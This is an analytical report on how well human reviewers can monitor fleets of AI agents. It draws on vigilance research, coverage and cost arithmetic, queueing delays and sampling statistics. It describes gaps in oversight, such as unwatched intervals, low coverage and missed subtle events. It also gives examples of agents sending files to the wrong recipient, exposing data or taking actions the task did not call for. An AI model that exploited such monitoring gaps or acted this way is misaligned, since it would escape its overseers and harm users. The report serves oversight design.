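Researchers who study how people control robots have a formula for how many robots one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich call this number the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to spend on it. If a robot can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the fan-out, or number of robots one person can handle, is (12 + 3) ÷ 3 = 5. The person attends to each robot in turn and returns to the first just as it needs attention again. If two robots need help at the same time, one has to wait.

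The formula suits agents that ask for help. Claude Code sessions among Anthropic's staff most recently averaged 3.3 interventions. If such a session lasted an hour and each intervention took three minutes, the agent would need about 10 minutes of attention and could work alone for the other 50, so one person could run about six agents at once.

That person would see only a sixth of each session, and an agent that sends a customer's file to the wrong address may not ask for help. If the reviewer must watch the whole session to catch such events, the neglect time is zero and the fan-out is one.

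Regular checks are a compromise between watching continuously and waiting for requests. For perimeter cameras, CPNI advises operators to look at each picture at least once every five minutes, if the site also has other approved protection, such as fences or intrusion detectors. A reviewer who watched each agent for 15 seconds could check 20 agents every five minutes and would see 5 percent of each session.

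An intruder may still be on the site when the operator next looks, and the fence or detector may have raised an alarm in the meantime. But in a five-minute gap between looks, an agent working at GPT-6 Astra's OSWorld rate would take about 20 steps and carry out 64 actions, enough to open a file, send it and return to a screen that looks normal.

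## How much an attentive viewer notices

A reviewer who watches every minute of a session can still miss an event plainly on the screen. The calculations for fleet A assume a detection probability p of 0.6. The real value depends mainly on how long the reviewer has been watching, how rare reportable events are, whether the reviewer knows what to look for, and how visible the event is. Most of the evidence comes from people watching radar, security cameras, baggage X-rays and medical images, so it applies to recordings of AI agents only by analogy.

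### How detection falls over time

During the Second World War, British radar observers hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips on their displays the longer they watched, even though they seemed highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a literature review for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes his experiment and the research that followed.

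In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches instead, and participants had to press a key when they noticed. Detections fell sharply between the first half-hour and the second, then more slowly for the rest of the session.

Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to See, it is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. The most widely supported explanation is that watching uses up mental resources faster than the brain restores them, though no theory explains all the results.

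Most laboratory tests copy the main features of Mackworth's. They last at least half an hour, and the signals are rare, unannounced and weak, although participants can see them clearly when told to look. Critics have asked whether results from such simple displays apply to real work. See describes several more realistic experiments that also found people's attention slipping:

- Forty-two working camera operators watched 90 minutes of video filmed in diamond-processing plants. About 23 percent lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third.
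- People looking for targets in pictures of forests and cities detected fewer of them, and reacted more slowly, as time went on.
- Thirty ships' officers stood four-hour watches in a simulator for eight days. They reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention at the end of a watch than at the beginning.

Detection doesn't always decline over time, even in a laboratory. A report in the *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* series from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes 48 men who watched a simulated air traffic control display for two hours. The display showed 4, 8 or 16 targets, with ten signals every half-hour. The men with 16 targets became slower to respond, but those with 4 or 8 showed no decline. According to the FAA, laboratory tests usually involve faint, brief signals. An agent's message or payment form, by contrast, may stay on the screen for several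 seconds.

See's review also covers conditions that affect how much people detect. They detect less when harmless events come more often. Cutting the waiting out of recordings could therefore lower p, because the agent's ordinary clicks would come faster. People do better when they can compare two things side by side instead of relying on memory, so showing the user's instructions or the original invoice next to the recording should help. Feedback, caffeine and a second observer also improved results, and chewing gum reduced the decrement.

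### Where the 20-minute and 22-minute claims come from

Articles and advertisements for surveillance products often claim that a viewer's attention falls below acceptable levels after 20 minutes. The usual source is Green (1999), *Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools*, a Sandia guide for schools.

The guide, which the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs provides online, advises most schools against assigning staff to watch live camera pictures. It describes experiments Sandia had run 20 years earlier, around 1979, in which people sat at monitors for several hours a day and watched for particular events. After 20 minutes, most people's attention had fallen "well below acceptable levels". The passage doesn't cite a report on the experiments or give the number of participants, the share of events they missed, or the acceptable level of attention.

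The claim is therefore based on experiments that a reader can't check. Its timing fits later research on the vigilance decrement, but that research shows when detection stops falling, not whether the remaining level is good enough for a particular job.

A more precise claim is that viewers miss 45 percent of activity after 12 minutes and 95 percent after 22. These figures don't appear to come from any study. In a version published by Asia Pacific Security Magazine, an operator watching two cameras becomes 95 percent less effective in a little over 22 minutes. The article cites "studies" without naming any. Avigilon's *Enhancing Human Attention Span With Self-Learning Video Analytics* (2023), a paper from a company that sells camera systems, credits Green with the finding that guards miss up to 95 percent of activity after 20 minutes. Green's passage on watching monitors has no such figure,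 so Green's claim and the 95 percent claim have probably been merged.

On an IPVM discussion page, *How Many Camera Views Can Be Effectively Monitored?*, someone in the industry asked for the study behind the usual limits on how many cameras to watch and for how long. One contributor replied that attention halves every 20 minutes "according to some studies" and promised to find the French references, but nobody produced a study supporting the figure. Donald mentions a similar claim, that attention drifts after 15 minutes, in her thesis on camera operators, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*. She calls the evidence anecdotal and notes that nobody has linked it to detection.

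*The Human Ceiling*, a paper from the security-software company Ambient.ai, still repeats the 20-minute claim and credits it to both Mackworth and the 1999 guide.

The 95 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with measured results. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), a news report, describes experiments in which people watched simulated pictures from several cameras for two hours. Only two threats appeared, and participants failed to detect them correctly about 45 percent of the time, so they caught about 55 percent. The popular figures imply that a viewer would catch only about 14 percent of events spread evenly over two hours. This estimate assumes that the viewer catches everything at first, that detection falls steadily to 55 percent at 12 minutes and 5 percent at 22 minutes, and that it stays at 5 percent after that.

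### When reportable events are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) cites an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people searched simulated luggage. Participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the bags contained one, 16 percent when one bag in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

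Part of the reason is that people become more reluctant to report anything. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such results, separates this reluctance from sensitivity, the viewer's ability to tell targets from harmless items. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of targets reported) − z(share of harmless items reported)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50 percent at 0 and lower percentages below 0. In one visual task in See's review, participants detected 40.5 percent of targets and wrongly reported 5.2 percent of harmless items, which gives d′ = −0.24 − (−1.63) = 1.39.

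If the same people became more cautious about reporting and wrongly reported only 1 percent of harmless items, they would detect about 17 percent of the targets instead of 40.5 percent, assuming their ability to tell the two apart stayed the same. A manager who praises a reviewer for raising few false alarms could therefore be rewarding someone who misses more events.

Rare targets can also make people stop looking sooner. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, describe a model in which people searching for rare targets spend less time on each image and need more evidence before they report something, but their underlying sensitivity doesn't change.

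Reportable events in agents' sessions may be rarer than the targets in these experiments. If one session in 100 contains an event, fleet A's reviewer, who watches 20 one-hour sessions a week, will watch one such session about every five weeks. At a detection probability of 0.6, they will notice an event about every eight weeks, or about every 19 months if only one session in 1,000 contains one. A reviewer with so little practice may well do worse than 0.6. The Carnegie Mellon researcher quoted by FMLink suggests training guards by repeatedly showing them rare events.

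### Knowing what to look for

A person who concentrates on one thing can miss something else in full view. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris, people counted basketball passes in a video while someone in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the game. Of the 192 participants, 46 percent did not notice the gorilla or the woman.

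Näsholm and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in security monitoring. Their participants were 84 infantry personnel who regularly watched camera footage for their work and 87 civilians with no experience of it. Everyone watched a scene in an alley, where a group of people argued, appeared to make a drug deal and stole a bicycle. They had to describe anything suspicious aloud, as if reporting to a colleague.

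During the scene, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. In one version she left a suspicious parcel on the ground, and in the other she wore a pirate costume with an eye patch and a parrot. The researchers used a questionnaire and the participants' live descriptions to count how many people had missed her. Under a strict rule, participants had noticed her only if they described her correctly, while a lenient rule accepted any mention of someone in the background.

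| How the researchers counted | Missed the woman with the parcel | Missed the pirate |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, strict rule | 55% | 79% |
| Questionnaire, lenient rule | 24% | 54% |
| Live description, strict rule | 70% | 89% |
| Live description, lenient rule | 54% | 60% |

The live figures may be too high, because participants were already busy describing the argument when the woman appeared. By the strict questionnaire count, 66 percent of all participants missed her.

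The soldiers' experience didn't help them notice the parcel. They missed it somewhat more often than the civilians did, 61 percent to 50, but the difference was not statistically significant. The length of the video made no significant difference either, though some participants watched for about two minutes and others for 43, most of it nearly empty footage. Those who watched the long video may have relaxed and then started paying attention again when the argument began.

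Before the main experiment, the researchers told 20 other people to look for the woman in the short video, and all 20 saw her. So people may detect an event every time if they are looking for it, but may be more likely to miss it than to see it if they are concentrating on another part of the scene.

Expertise in a related task offers only limited protection against missing something unexpected. In another experiment that Näsholm and colleagues describe, radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules while a picture of a gorilla faded in and out. Eighty-three percent of the radiologists did not report the gorilla.

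A reviewer checking whether an agent entered the right invoice amounts could similarly overlook a browser tab that the agent opened for no reason. The company could ask the reviewer to watch each session twice, first for errors in the task and then for actions the task didn't call for. But that would add an hour of playback for each recorded hour and raise the review ratio from 1.25 to at least 2.25.

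People who review recorded footage often know more about the target than people who watch live. In their 2008 report for the UK Home Office, Hillstrom and colleagues note that police officers reviewing recordings know that something has happened and have usually been briefed on the case. They recommend a full briefing, because reviewers do worse when they have the wrong idea of what they are looking for. Their advice draws heavily on other kinds of inspection and search, since they found very little research on how well people review footage.

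Someone reviewing an agent's sessions has the same advantage if a customer has complained about a missing file, because they know the agent may have deleted something and can look for the moment it happened. A reviewer who picks sessions without a hint doesn't know whether there is anything to find. p is therefore probably higher for investigating a complaint than for routine review, and a company shouldn't use one value to estimate the other.

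Reviewers also can't judge p from their own impressions. Hillstrom and colleagues warn that people are bad at detecting differences between pieces of footage and often expect to do better than they do. Teaching reviewers about these limits makes them less prone to such mistakes.

### How visible the event is

Some events are easy to see but hard to recognise as errors, such as a wrong figure that the reviewer has to check against an invoice. Omissions are even harder to spot. If an agent fails to attach a contract to an email, nothing on the screen looks wrong, so the reviewer has to remember that the attachment should be there.

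Playback speed and picture quality also affect how much a viewer notices. People detect more signals when the signals last longer, according to See. At double speed, a four-second warning is visible for only two seconds. A review by Hillstrom and colleagues found that low contrast and coarse resolution make objects harder to recognise. If a company compresses its videos heavily to save storage, a reviewer may see that the agent filled out a form but be unable to read the account number.

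Sound can make an event easier to notice. In the experiment with the 40.5 percent detection rate, participants who only heard the signals detected 53.4 percent of them, and those who both saw and heard them detected 60 percent. Playing a tone whenever an agent opens a new website or submits a form might help a reviewer in the same way, if the tone is rare enough to be informative.

People searching for hidden objects can miss most of them. In 2006, undercover agents tried to get bombs and guns past baggage screeners at Newark Liberty International Airport, hiding some under bottles of water or a bandage. The screeners failed 20 of 22 tests.

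Events missing from the recording lower the share of all events that a reviewer notices. If recordings show 80 percent of a fleet's reportable events and the reviewer notices 60 percent of those, the reviewer notices 48 percent of all reportable events (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48).

### Workplaces where detection held up

The best evidence against a large vigilance decrement comes from breast screening in England, where two experts independently examine each woman's X-rays for signs of cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the work of 360 experts on X-rays from 1,069,566 women. The experts' detection of cancer didn't fall even after they had examined the X-rays of 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, which takes two hours at the median speed of 36 seconds per woman.

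The experts did change in other ways as they worked. Their average time per woman fell from 73.7 seconds at the start to 55.1 seconds by the 200th woman. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent. They still found as many cancers, so their overall accuracy improved.

The researchers checked whether the order of the cases explained these changes. In one part of the data, the two experts examined the same group of women in opposite orders, and both became faster and called fewer women back as they went on. The pattern also held when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, so differences between experts who took many breaks and those who took few don't explain it.

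Studies in real workplaces are rare. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four had investigated it in real work:

- **Early radar.** Detection fell after 30 minutes among operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. The report was brief and didn't give the number of participants.
- **Later radar.** Researchers mixed simulated aircraft into the live picture and found no decrement among 16 operators. See describes what appears to be the same study and adds that detection did fall on the shift from midnight to 7 a.m.
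- **Baggage X-rays.** Some screeners worked for their usual 20 minutes. Others could continue for up to an hour and take a break when they chose. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats.
- **Breast screening in Norway.** In the work of 148 radiologists on images from 610,104 women, the number of cancers detected fell by about 5 percent over the first 100 cases, and false alarms fell by 19 percent. The study left out cancers that the radiologists had missed, and they may have put difficult cases aside for later.

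Several differences could explain why laboratories find a larger decrement. Participants in an experiment know that a mistake won't leave someone's cancer untreated. They also usually have to work at the experimenter's pace, while the English experts set their own and chose when to rest. The experts had also trained for years on one kind of image. They can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second whether an image contains something abnormal, so they may lose little by searching faster.

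Reviewing agents' recordings resembles breast screening in some ways. The reviewer can pause, rewind and take a break when tired. They can also review an agent's overnight work during the day, which avoids the night shift, when radar operators did worse.

But someone reviewing an agent's activity has to follow a continuous series of actions in many different programs, and probably has much less training and feedback. They also can't read an email in a quarter of a second. If they speed up during the day as the breast-screening experts did, they may miss more. Reviewing separate screenshots and making a decision on each one would be closer to what the experts did.

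### Averaging detection over a shift

If detection changes during a shift, p should be its average over the time the reviewer spends watching. Let p(t) be the detection probability after t minutes. If events are equally likely at any time, the average over T minutes is

p̄ = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ p(t) dt

Suppose detection starts at p₀, falls steadily for D minutes, and then stays at p₁. If the reviewer watches for at least D minutes, the average becomes

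p̄ = p₁ + (p₀ − p₁) × D/(2T)

The table compares a steep curve with a nearly flat one over two hours, the length of Mackworth's test. Both start at 0.8 and fall for 30 minutes, which is within the usual range for laboratory experiments. The steep curve falls by half, to 0.4, and the nearly flat one falls by 5 percent, to 0.76, the same relative fall as in the Norwegian screening study. The starting value and the size of the steep fall are assumptions.

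| Time spent watching | Average p, steep curve | Average p, flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 minutes | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 30–60 minutes | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 60–90 minutes | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 90–120 minutes | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Whole two hours | 0.45 | 0.765 |

The assumed value of 0.6 is almost exactly halfway between the two averages. If a rest after every 25 minutes restored detection completely, the reviewer would average 0.63 on the steep curve, close to the assumed value, and 0.78 on the flat one.

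Fleet A has 5 percent coverage. Its effective coverage would be 2.3 percent on the steep curve and 3.8 percent on the flat one, compared with 3 percent at the assumed value. The estimate therefore depends on whether the laboratory or the workplace studies are the better guide, but fleet A's reviewer would miss more than 96 percent of reportable events either way.

### Choosing and measuring p

The curves show only the effect of time, and both start at 0.8. That starting value may be reasonable for events the reviewer is looking for. People in the luggage experiment still detected 70 percent of targets when only one bag in a hundred contained one. In the English data, screening found 81 percent of the cancers that came to light at screening or within three years (8,761 of 10,807). Two experts examined every woman's images, although some of the remaining cancers may not have been visible at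 screening.

A starting detection rate of 0.8 is probably too high for unexpected events. In the alley experiment, 45 percent of participants saw and correctly described the woman with the parcel. If detection started at 0.45, fell by half over the first 30 minutes and then stayed level, the average over two hours would be about 0.25.

An average of 0.6 can also hide large differences between kinds of event. Suppose half of the reportable events are conspicuous, such as opening a banking site during an unrelated task, and the reviewer notices 90 percent of them. The other half are subtle, such as a wrong digit, and the reviewer notices 30 percent. The average is 0.6, but fleet A's effective coverage is 4.5 percent for the conspicuous events and 1.5 percent for the subtle ones. A company that worries mainly about wrong digits should use 0.3 rather than 0.6.

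None of these studies tested people watching computer-use agents, so a company would do better to measure p for its own reviewers. It could put sessions with known events among the ordinary recordings and count how many of those events its reviewers report. Donald describes the same method in factories, which have placed faulty items on inspection lines, and in airports, which add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Hillstrom and colleagues recommend testing reviewers periodically with footage made for the purpose.

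If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted events, the estimate of p is 0.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.72. At one planted session per reviewer per week, fleet A would need almost a year to run 50 tests. Fleet B, with five reviewers, would need ten weeks, and fleet C could finish in one week. Each test would take one of the 20 recorded hours a reviewer can get through in a week, or 5 percent.

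The result will probably be too high if real events are rarer than the planted ones. With one test in every 20 sessions, at least 5 percent of the sessions the reviewer watches contain an event. If the real rate is one in 1,000, the reviewer sees events about 50 times as often as they would without the tests, and the prevalence effect suggests that they will catch a larger share of them. Continuing the tests permanently would reduce this problem, because the reviewer would then look for real events under the conditions in which the company measured p.

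## What fraction of agent activity gets watched

Coverage is the number of recorded hours a company's reviewers can get through in a week, divided by the number its agents produce:

f = (reviewers × W ÷ r) ÷ G

Effective coverage is f × p. Under the standard assumptions, each reviewer gets through 20 recorded hours a week. Fleet A has one reviewer, fleet B has five and fleet C has 50.

| Fleet | Hours reviewed per week | Hours recorded per week | Coverage (f) | Effective coverage (f × p) | Reviewers needed to watch everything once |
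|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 400 | 5% | 3% | 20 |
| B | 100 | 33,600 | 0.30% | 0.18% | 1,680 |
| C | 1,000 | 5,040,000 | 0.02% | 0.012% | 252,000 |

If sessions last an hour, people watch one session in 20 in fleet A, one in 336 in fleet B and one in 5,040 in fleet C. Fleet C has 50 times as many reviewers as fleet A but 12,600 times as many recorded hours.

A company needs 8.4 reviewers for each agent that runs nonstop to watch all of its activity once. At a detection probability of 0.6, those reviewers would still miss 40 percent of reportable events.

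People at Anthropic seem to see an even smaller share of their own agents' activity than people do in fleet C. According to Mint, the company's software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts per 1,000. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people would receive one in every one to two million. Because the software selects those 50 for seriousness, they are far more likely to contain a problem than 50 picked at random. Employees may also look at the work of agents they started themselves.

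According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how much agent activity they monitor and how long review takes. These figures would need to separate checks by software from review by people. Anthropic could truthfully report that it monitors 100 percent of actions, because its software checks each one before the agent carries it out, but its staff receive only about 50 cases a week.

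### What watching costs

Two existing occupations give a rough range for a reviewer's pay. In May 2025, gambling surveillance officers in the US earned an average of $21.94 an hour and information security analysts earned $63.71, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). A surveillance officer's wage might be enough for a reviewer who looks for conspicuous events, but one who has to judge whether a command was dangerous would probably cost as much as an analyst.

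Employers also pay for benefits. Wages make up 70 percent of private employers' labour costs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), so the full hourly cost is about $31 for the officer and $91 for the analyst. Benefits include paid leave, so the calculation counts only the 36 hours a week that the standard reviewer is at work. Dividing the weekly cost by 20 recorded hours gives about $56 per recorded hour at the officer's wage and $164 at the analyst's.

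The next table spreads the reviewers' cost over every hour the agents run, including the hours nobody watches.

| Fleet | Cost per agent-hour now, officer's wage | Cost per agent-hour now, analyst's wage | Weekly cost of watching everything, officer's wage | Weekly cost of watching everything, analyst's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.82 | $8.19 | $22,600 | $65,500 |
| B | $0.17 | $0.49 | $1.9 million | $5.5 million |
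| C | $0.01 | $0.03 | $284 million | $826 million |

Review is cheap per agent-hour in fleets B and C only because people watch so little of the agents' activity. Watching everything would cost $56 or more per agent-hour in all three fleets, not counting managers, equipment and storage.

Fleet C would also have trouble finding the 252,000 reviewers it would need. The same wage survey counts 190,650 information security analysts and 9,520 gambling surveillance officers and investigators in the United States, which is fewer than 252,000 combined.

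### Which inputs matter

Coverage is proportional to the number of reviewers and the hours each one reviews per week, and inversely proportional to the review ratio and the number of recorded hours. Adding 10 percent more reviewers therefore raises coverage as much as having each reviewer spend 10 percent more hours reviewing. But a company can change some of these inputs much more than others.

| Change | Coverage multiplied by | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
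|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 0.30% | 0.020% |
| 30 reviewing hours a week instead of 25 | 1.2 | 6% | 0.36% | 0.024% |
| Twice as many reviewers | 2 | 10% | 0.60% | 0.040% |
| Half the review ratio | 2 | 10% | 0.60% | 0.040% |
| 70% waiting time cut from recordings | 3.3 | 17% | 0.99% | 0.066% |
| All four | 16 | 80% | 4.8% | 0.32% |

Watching everything would require 20 times the current coverage for fleet A, 336 times for fleet B and 5,040 times for fleet C. The four changes together would bring fleet A close to full coverage, but more than 95 percent of fleet B's recordings would still go unwatched.

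The combined result is also optimistic. In the earlier example, cutting the waiting multiplied coverage by only 1.6 to 2.3, because pauses and notes took at least as long as before. Once the company has cut the waiting, less playback remains to speed up, so it is harder to halve the review ratio as well.

Better detection raises effective coverage but not coverage itself. Raising p from 0.6 to 1, the maximum, would increase effective coverage by a factor of 1.7. For fleet B, that would mean noticing 0.30 percent of events instead of 0.18 percent.

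Faster review can lower p. A company that halves the review ratio by rushing its reviewers notices more events in total only if p stays above 0.3. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on how institutions cope with growing AI output, cites evidence of this trade-off from patent offices. When promotions left examiners less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

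### Low and high cases

The low case combines the strict schedule with a review ratio of 2, so each reviewer reviews 10 recorded hours a week. It sets p at 0.25, the earlier estimate for unexpected events. The high case uses 40 recorded hours a week per reviewer and the average p of 0.765 from the nearly flat detection curve. Fleet sizes and staff stay the same.

| Fleet | Coverage, low | Coverage, high | Effective coverage, low | Effective coverage, high |
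|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5% | 10% | 0.63% | 7.7% |
| B | 0.15% | 0.60% | 0.037% | 0.46% |
| C | 0.010% | 0.040% | 0.0025% | 0.030% |

The assumptions about reviewers make effective coverage about 12 times as high in each fleet's high case as in its low case. They do not change the order of the fleets, because fleet B's high case is below fleet A's low case, and fleet C's high case is below fleet B's low case. The number of recorded hours per reviewer affects coverage more than all the uncertainty about how well people watch.

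### What happens as the fleet grows

If a fleet doubles every six months and the number of reviewers stays the same, coverage halves every six months. After t months it is

f(t) = f(0) × 2^(−t/6)

Fleet A would fall from 5 percent to 0.31 percent in two years, about where fleet B is now.

| Months | Agents | Coverage with one reviewer | Coverage if the company hires one more reviewer every six months | Reviewers needed to stay at 5% |
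|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 6 | 20 | 2.5% | 5% | 2 |
| 12 | 40 | 1.25% | 3.75% | 4 |
| 18 | 80 | 0.63% | 2.5% | 8 |
| 24 | 160 | 0.31% | 1.6% | 16 |

Steady hiring keeps up with the review workload for the first six months and then falls behind. Naito proves that if the workload grows by a constant percentage and capacity grows by a constant amount, capacity eventually falls behind, however much spare capacity the institution has at the start. Extra capacity only delays this. If the workload grows 30 percent a year and the number of reviewers is fixed, doubling their capacity delays it by 2.6 years. If the workload doubles every six months, doubling capacity delays it by six months, and eliminating waiting that takes up 70 percent of review time delays it by about ten months at best.

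Slowing the growth has a more lasting effect. If fleet A doubled every year instead of every six months, its coverage after two years would be 1.25 percent, four times as high as at the faster rate. Naito's argument concerns patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot control how much outsiders submit. But a company that runs its own agents can decide how many to start, so falling coverage is partly its own choice.

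The six-month doubling is an assumption. Business Today reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, but this doesn't measure the number of agents, which may have grown more slowly or more quickly. People already seem to be struggling to keep up. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

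### When recordings arrive faster than people can review them

A backlog can form when a company requires a person to review certain recordings, such as every session in which an agent makes a payment, but not when reviewers just watch whatever they have time for.

Suppose fleet A's rules require review of 25 recorded hours a week. The reviewer can watch 20, so the backlog grows by five hours a week. After a year the backlog is 260 hours, or 13 weeks of work, and a new recording waits about 13 weeks if the reviewer watches recordings in the order they arrive. If the rules required review of all 400 hours, the backlog after a year would take the reviewer 19 years to clear.

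The US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software security flaws, has such a backlog. Its analysts add details to each reported flaw, such as its severity and the products it affects. Reports increased by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), which works out at 29 percent a year. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at the government agency that runs the database, told a conference in April 2026 that "our backlog keeps increasing", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* reports. After more than two years of falling behind, the agency decided to give priority to the most serious flaws and stopped routinely adding details to older entries.

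### Delay below the limit

Recordings can wait a long time even if reviewers have enough hours to get through them all. In the simplest model of a queue, recordings arrive at random, the time each one takes to review varies, and one reviewer takes them in order. The average wait before review starts is

average wait = average review time × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the load, or the share of the reviewer's capacity that the arriving recordings take up. The table applies the formula to a reviewer who can handle 20 one-hour sessions a week at 75 minutes each.

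| Load | Sessions arriving per week | Average wait, as a multiple of review time | Average wait in reviewing hours | Sessions that wait more than a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 1.25 | almost none |
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 5 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 18 | 9 | 11.25 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 19 | 23.75 | 35% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 99 | 123.75 | 81% |

The reviewer has 25 reviewing hours a week, so a wait of 23.75 hours lasts almost a full week. The wait grows steeply with load because a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up. If ten extra sessions arrive at once, a reviewer at 80 percent load can fit in four of them a week and clears them in two and a half weeks. A reviewer at 95 percent load can fit in only one a week and needs ten weeks.

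Real waits may be shorter or longer than the model predicts. The average wait would be half as long if every review took exactly 75 minutes, and longer if many agents finished at the same time each evening.

A shared queue also shortens the wait. If five reviewers each take the next recording when they are free, as fleet B could arrange, the average wait is about 40 minutes of reviewing time at 80 percent load and 4.4 hours at 95 percent. Together, the five can still review only 100 recorded hours a week.

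### Deletion and harm during the delay

A recording is useful only if it still exists when the reviewer gets to it. At 95 percent load, about a third of the sessions in the table would wait longer than Copilot Studio's default seven-day retention period, so their detailed logs would be deleted before review began. Each deletion would, however, shorten the queue for the remaining sessions.

Keeping recordings longer would solve that problem only while the load stays below 100 percent. If fleet A's reviewer had to watch all 400 hours a week, they would still watch 20 and miss 380, however long the company kept the recordings. Longer storage would also let staff go back to a session after a customer complained.

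But storage also grows with the fleet. Fleet C would hold about 5 million hours of recordings if it kept them for seven days and 65 million if it kept them for 90. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients, and argue that logging every step those agents take would make storage and processing impractically expensive.

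Some harm is done long before a reviewer starts. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. At 80 percent load, the average recording waits five reviewing hours, or about one working day. A reviewer who found a similar exposure after that delay could close it, but could not recover the data from anyone who had copied it.

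Delay also gives an error time to spread. If all of fleet B's agents follow the same faulty instruction, they run for a combined 4,800 more hours each day that the first recording waits for review. A wrong payment may be reversible for only a day. If half of the events that fleet A's reviewer notices are found after that, effective coverage is still 3 percent, but the reviewer catches only 1.5 percent in time to undo the harm.

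*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, advises companies to cap each person's review load and track how long items have been waiting. When the load exceeds the cap, the report recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. It warns that reviewers can be overloaded without anyone noticing, well before the overload lets a particular failure through.

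Such a limit could be very restrictive. For fleet B's five reviewers to watch 5 percent of all recordings, the fleet could produce only 2,000 hours of recordings a week, enough for about 12 agents running nonstop instead of 200. Fleet C's 50 reviewers could cover about 119 agents at the same rate, instead of 30,000.

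## What a small watched sample can and cannot show

A company can have reviewers watch sessions to catch bad ones, meaning those that contain a reportable event, so that someone can repair the damage. It can also use the watched sessions to estimate how common bad sessions are. The examples assume that 0.1 percent of sessions are bad and that every session lasts an hour.

### The chance of catching a bad session

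The chance that reviewers catch a given bad session is the effective coverage, f × p, so they miss it with probability 1 − f × p. If there are M bad sessions and each catch is independent of the others, reviewers miss all of them with probability (1 − f × p)^M. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f × p)^M

Fleet B runs 33,600 sessions a week, of which about 34 are bad. With an effective coverage of 0.18 percent, its reviewers have about a 6 percent chance of catching at least one of them in any given week. The median wait for a first catch is about 12 weeks, and by then about 400 bad sessions have happened.

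| Fleet | Bad sessions per week | Chance of catching a given one | Chance of catching at least one in a week | Median wait for a first catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 3% | 1.2% | 57 weeks |
| B | 34 | 0.18% | 6% | 12 weeks |
| C | 5,040 | 0.012% | 45% | 2 weeks |

Fleet C has the lowest coverage but the best chance of catching a bad session. If bad sessions are equally common in every fleet, that chance depends almost entirely on how many sessions people watch, and fleet C's reviewers watch 1,000 a week.

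Catching one bad session is more useful if the others have the same cause. If a single faulty instruction caused all 5,040 of fleet C's bad sessions, one catch may be enough for the company to fix it. If each session had its own cause, the company has dealt with one and knows nothing about the other 5,039.

### When reviewers find nothing

In most weeks, fleet B's reviewers find nothing. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described how to interpret such results in a 1983 medical paper. Under their "rule of three", if none of n patients has had a complication, a doctor can be 95 percent confident that the complication rate is at most 3/n.

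Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain where the 3 comes from. If the rate is q, the chance of seeing no complication in n independent patients is (1 − q)^n. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − q is about −q when q is small, so q ≈ 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

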